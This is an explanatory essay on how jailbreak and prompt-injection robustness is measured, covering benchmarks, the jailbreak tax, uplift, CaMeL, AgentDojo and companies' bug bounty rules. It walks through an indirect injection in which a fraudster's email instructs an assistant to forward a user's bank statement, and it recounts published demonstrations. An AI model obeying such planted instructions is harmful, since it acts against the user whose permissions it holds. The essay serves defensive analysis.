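Testing with a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure how well a system would resist an attack designed for it. RobustBench's attacks on image classifiers are also fixed, but they search each classifier for its own weak points. MLCommons chose the settings of its attacks by trying them on three models, then used the resulting prompts on all eight. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence can be far more successful. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, but this also makes the test hard for outsiders to check or strengthen.

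The judge also makes errors. On 859 replies labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would never report a total as low as 18.65%. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than typical ones, so the error rates can't be used to correct the published totals. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the totals as precise, but they consider the judge consistent enough to rank systems, provided it makes similar mistakes on each.

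The benchmark also cannot yet show progress over time. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since. Image researchers kept the perturbation limit at 8/255 for years, partly so that results would stay comparable.

### What the attacker gains

The remaining approach, used by Souly and colleagues in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), allows any prompt and measures how useful the reply is. According to Maple and colleagues, StrongREJECT is based on the observation that a model may stop refusing and still say nothing useful, so a simple count of successes makes attacks look more effective than they are. It scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply was.

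A jailbroken model's reply can be convincing but wrong. To measure accuracy, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then used eight jailbreaks to get replies and checked whether the answers were correct. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

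Cunningham and colleagues also found that jailbreaks of real safeguards made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly. With two of the jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

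This brings back a limit like the spammer's, because a jailbreaker has to use the reply, and a disguise that confuses the classifier may also confuse the model. Unlike ε, this limit comes from the attacker's purpose, so nobody has to invent it, but it isn't a fixed number. The difference between 32.3% and 49% suggests that attackers who keep looking will find disguises that degrade the model's replies less, as Cunningham and colleagues also conclude.

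GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report both how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. Either figure alone can mislead, since people may bypass a safeguard in an hour but get a nearly useless model.

Even accurate answers may add little if the attacker could have got them elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore defines uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker can complete by attacking a strong model with safeguards, minus the share completed by a weak model that will answer anything it is asked. If an attacker completes 60 of 100 tasks by jailbreaking the strong model and the weak model completes 55, the attack success rate is 60% but the uplift is only 5 percentage points.

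This definition also covers an attacker who never gets a prohibited reply, a case the usual definition would not count as a jailbreak. The attacker asks the strong model only questions that look innocent, and uses the answers to complete a task that the weak model couldn't do alone. Glukhov and colleagues likewise studied how people could assemble harmful knowledge from harmless answers. To stop such an attacker, a company would have to look for patterns across many conversations, or refuse questions that students and engineers ask every day.

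A drawback of measuring uplift is that the result depends on the weak model. When someone releases a better model without safeguards, the uplift from every jailbreak of the strong model falls, even though the strong model's safeguards have not improved. The measure is therefore better suited to deciding how much a jailbreak matters than to comparing defences from different years.

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and see what they can do. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks. If a model doesn't improve what a novice can do, jailbreaking it won't help the novice either, however often the jailbreak works. But a trial of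 this size could miss a modest effect, and experts might benefit where novices don't. The models also dated from mid-2025, and testing newer ones this way would require another group of novices, whereas MLCommons can run its 264 requests on a new model as soon as it comes out.

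## Which attacks companies treat as security flaws, 2023 to 2026

Many AI companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, so they have to decide which attacks count. Google and OpenAI pay for reports of some prompt injections, in which a third party puts instructions into material that a model reads. Their main programmes don't pay for reports of ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI has a separate programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

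The distinction between prompt injections and jailbreaks makes sense in the older security vocabulary. A prompt injection has an outside attacker and an identifiable victim, and it succeeds when the system does something nobody authorised, while a jailbreak often has none of these features.

### An email written for the assistant

Suppose a shopkeeper uses a language-model assistant that can search her mailbox and send messages. Every morning she asks it to summarise her new mail. A fraudster wants her latest bank statement, which is in the mailbox, so he sends her an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the statement.

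The fraudster wants the assistant to send the statement to an address they control. They know the shopkeeper's email address and which assistant she uses. The assistant's designer should assume, by Kerckhoffs's principle, that the fraudster also knows how it works and what defences it has. The fraudster can send her emails of any length and wording, but can't type into her conversation with the assistant, change the developer's instructions or log in to her account.

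Anyone can check whether the attack worked by looking in the sent mail folder. The fraudster's text has also crossed a trust boundary of the kind engineers draw on a STRIDE diagram, because a stranger's words directed a program that acts with the shopkeeper's permissions.

Suppose the shopkeeper herself talks the assistant into writing a phishing email. She is the attacker, and the people she might defraud are not in the conversation. The assistant hasn't used any permission that she lacks. Deciding whether the attack succeeded means judging how harmful the email is and whether she could have written it without help. Microsoft draws its version of this distinction by calling jailbreaks direct attacks and instructions hidden in an email indirect ones (Ho, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*).

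Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, they put text on a web page that made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get the user to reveal their real name. In another, an email assistant they had built read a message containing an injection and forwarded it to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. They argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

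### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. An attacker gets it to use permissions that the attacker lacks. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory. The system's billing file was in that directory. A user who could not change the file directly told the compiler to write its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. B was also a confused deputy in the first protocol that Dolev and Yao broke, because B decrypted A's secret for the saboteur.

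In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to an older problem, SQL injection. A website vulnerable to SQL injection builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so if that text contains a further command, the database runs it too. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never treat the text as a command. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

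David C, a technical director at the centre, argued that prompt injection has no such remedy. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or scan it for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but the model itself doesn't enforce the distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

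The resulting advice is to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the shopkeeper's assistant had opened the fraudster's email, it could do only what a stranger may do with her mailbox. It could still summarise the email, but not forward a bank statement. The rule is strict, because the assistant also couldn't look up an order to answer a genuine customer. David C adds that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

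### Counting unauthorised actions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures prompt injection by its effects. It gives a model tools for email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat, along with 97 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill. The researchers paired these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, the model encounters an injected instruction while doing its task, and a program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has gone to the attacker. The benchmark reports how often the model completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

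The measurement doesn't need a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, so it avoids much of the trouble with jailbreak scores. But it can be precise even when the attacks tested are weak. In the original tests, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing models, and 8% of the time when a detector screened what the tools returned. Nasr and colleagues later found that injections adapted to a defence succeeded far more often than fixed ones.

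*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL tries to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the attack is. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her assistant to send the latest bank statement to her accountant, whose address is at the bottom of the accountant's last email.

1. A privileged model sees only the shopkeeper's request. It writes a short program: find the accountant's last email, extract the address, find the statement, send it.
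2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks a security policy.

An injection in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the email. It might still make the quarantined model return the fraudster's address instead of the accountant's. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, and the policy might forbid sending bank documents to such an address unless the shopkeeper approves.

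CaMeL therefore protects the plan roughly as a parameterised query protects a database command. The guarantee covers every possible wording of the injection. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies the design in systems of several cooperating models, predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

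CaMeL limits what the fraudster's text can cause. It sets no bound ε on the text itself and doesn't restrict how many emails the fraudster sends. Its guarantee is only as good as the policy. If the policy lets bank documents go to any address in the shopkeeper's contacts, a fraudster who is already a contact can receive one. If the policy requires her to approve too many messages, she may start approving them without looking.

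An attack can also do harm without any unauthorised action. The fraudster's email could make the quarantined model report that the bank has a new telephone number, and the shopkeeper might ring it. The CaMeL paper also acknowledges side channels like the one Kocher exploited. An attacker may, for example, learn private data from how many times a program repeats a step. And if the shopkeeper asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's email says, the privileged model can't write the whole plan in advance, because the plan depends on what the email says.

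### What Google pays for

In October 2023, Google published criteria for AI bug reports (Google, 2023). It accepts reports of injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets, and of injections into tools whose output is used for decisions that directly affect other users. It excludes jailbreaks, which it describes as using a product to generate objectionable, misleading or false content "in your own session".

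The same criteria cover adversarial examples. A researcher who can reliably make a security control misclassify something qualifies for a reward as long as an attacker could plausibly exploit the mistake to cause harm. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a bus would therefore earn nothing unless somebody could gain from the error. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for research papers to meet a similar standard.

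In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI programme. Its examples of qualifying attacks include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Before bonuses, the top reward is $20,000, for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000. Bonuses can raise a single payment to $30,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports.

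Both outlets also list "prompt injections" among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google's examples of attacks that earn a reward include injections, so the exclusion presumably refers to instructions that users give a model in their own sessions.

Google's explanation is mostly about how it handles reports. It says that a bounty for finding security and abuse problems is the wrong format for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, add that the feedback button inside each product records details like the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and then retrain the whole model.

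Microsoft's severity ratings make a similar distinction. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if the attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click on something. Adversarial examples get the same ratings for the same effects, so the size of the change to the input doesn't matter. Microsoft lists harmful content separately, without severity ratings. In 2024 it had said that a jailbreak, as a technique, should have no severity of its own, because severity depends on the result.

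### Bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold keeps OpenAI from spending time on flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, but a fraudster who emailed it to 1,000 users could expect about 100 successes.

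OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this public programme, giving as examples those that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It has paid for biology jailbreaks under separate rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that, in a new conversation, got the model to answer all five test questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI made this an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward and said it would cover GPT-5.6 and later models. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

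The secrecy helps keep working jailbreaks out of circulation, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many people have tried or how close they came.

Anthropic makes the same division. The May 2026 version of its public bounty policy covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and gives researchers an email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't name prompt injection, but it treats bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, as a vulnerability. An injection that made Claude Code run a command without asking would count as one. Under the policy, users who choose to let Claude Code edit files without asking are responsible for what happens when other software runs those files.

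Anthropic has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks through separate programmes, including trials of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system if they could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5, it also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

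OpenAI most recently changed its rewards for conventional flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. OpenAI therefore offers more for a universal biology jailbreak ($50,000) than for most critical software flaws. Evidently, a company can rule an attack out of scope for a bounty and still consider it important.

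### Vulnerability, content problem or breach of policy

The best argument for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is that some safeguards protect people outside the conversation. If a company justifies releasing a model by saying its classifiers will stop novices from getting help with a weapon, a repeatable way past those classifiers defeats a security control. It shouldn't matter that the attacker is a customer, since a bank would also want to know about a trick that gives cardholders unlimited guesses at a PIN. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers many companies' models, lists jailbreaks as a category, though it excludes some subjects.

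A draft scale from Anthropic shows how a company might rank such reports. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

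One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, but today it would be at level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The level drops even though the model does the same thing, because the level measures uplift, which shrinks as other tools improve. By contrast, a prompt injection that leaks the shopkeeper's bank statement violates her privacy even if the fraudster had another way to get it.

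Those who call jailbreaks a content problem can argue that they often leave nothing specific to repair. Engineers can correct a faulty permission check in an afternoon, but teaching a model to refuse more reliably may require retraining it on many examples, and a single report helps little. OpenAI says it may reward unlisted flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which many jailbreaks lack. Most jailbroken replies are also fairly harmless, and a company that paid for every one would soon receive more reports than it could review.

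This is a good reason for sending routine jailbreaks to a feedback form, but it can't be the whole reason for treating injections differently. If David C is right, nobody can fully fix a model's weakness to injection either, yet Google pays for reports of injections. Injections have a victim and cause an unauthorised action, which explains Google's choice better. Google also had a category for problems without a clean fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature and need protections against large-scale exploitation. Many jailbreaks fit the description of an abuse risk, but the same rules exclude them.

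The case for treating a jailbreak as a breach of policy is strongest where the same answer is proper for one person and dangerous for another. Testers hired to attack a company's systems routinely write code that exploits software flaws. Anthropic says that such work is distinguished from a crime by who does it and with what authorisation. It expects to block these requests on Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to people it trusts. On this view, the user's conduct is at fault, and the remedies are identity checks, monitoring and account suspensions.

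Suspending accounts and similar remedies can prevent much of the harm from fraud or harassment, which usually take repeated use. They are much weaker against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers and doesn't mind losing the account. Against that person, the safeguard has to work the first time, so a company that relies on it has good reason to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability, whichever programme pays for the report.
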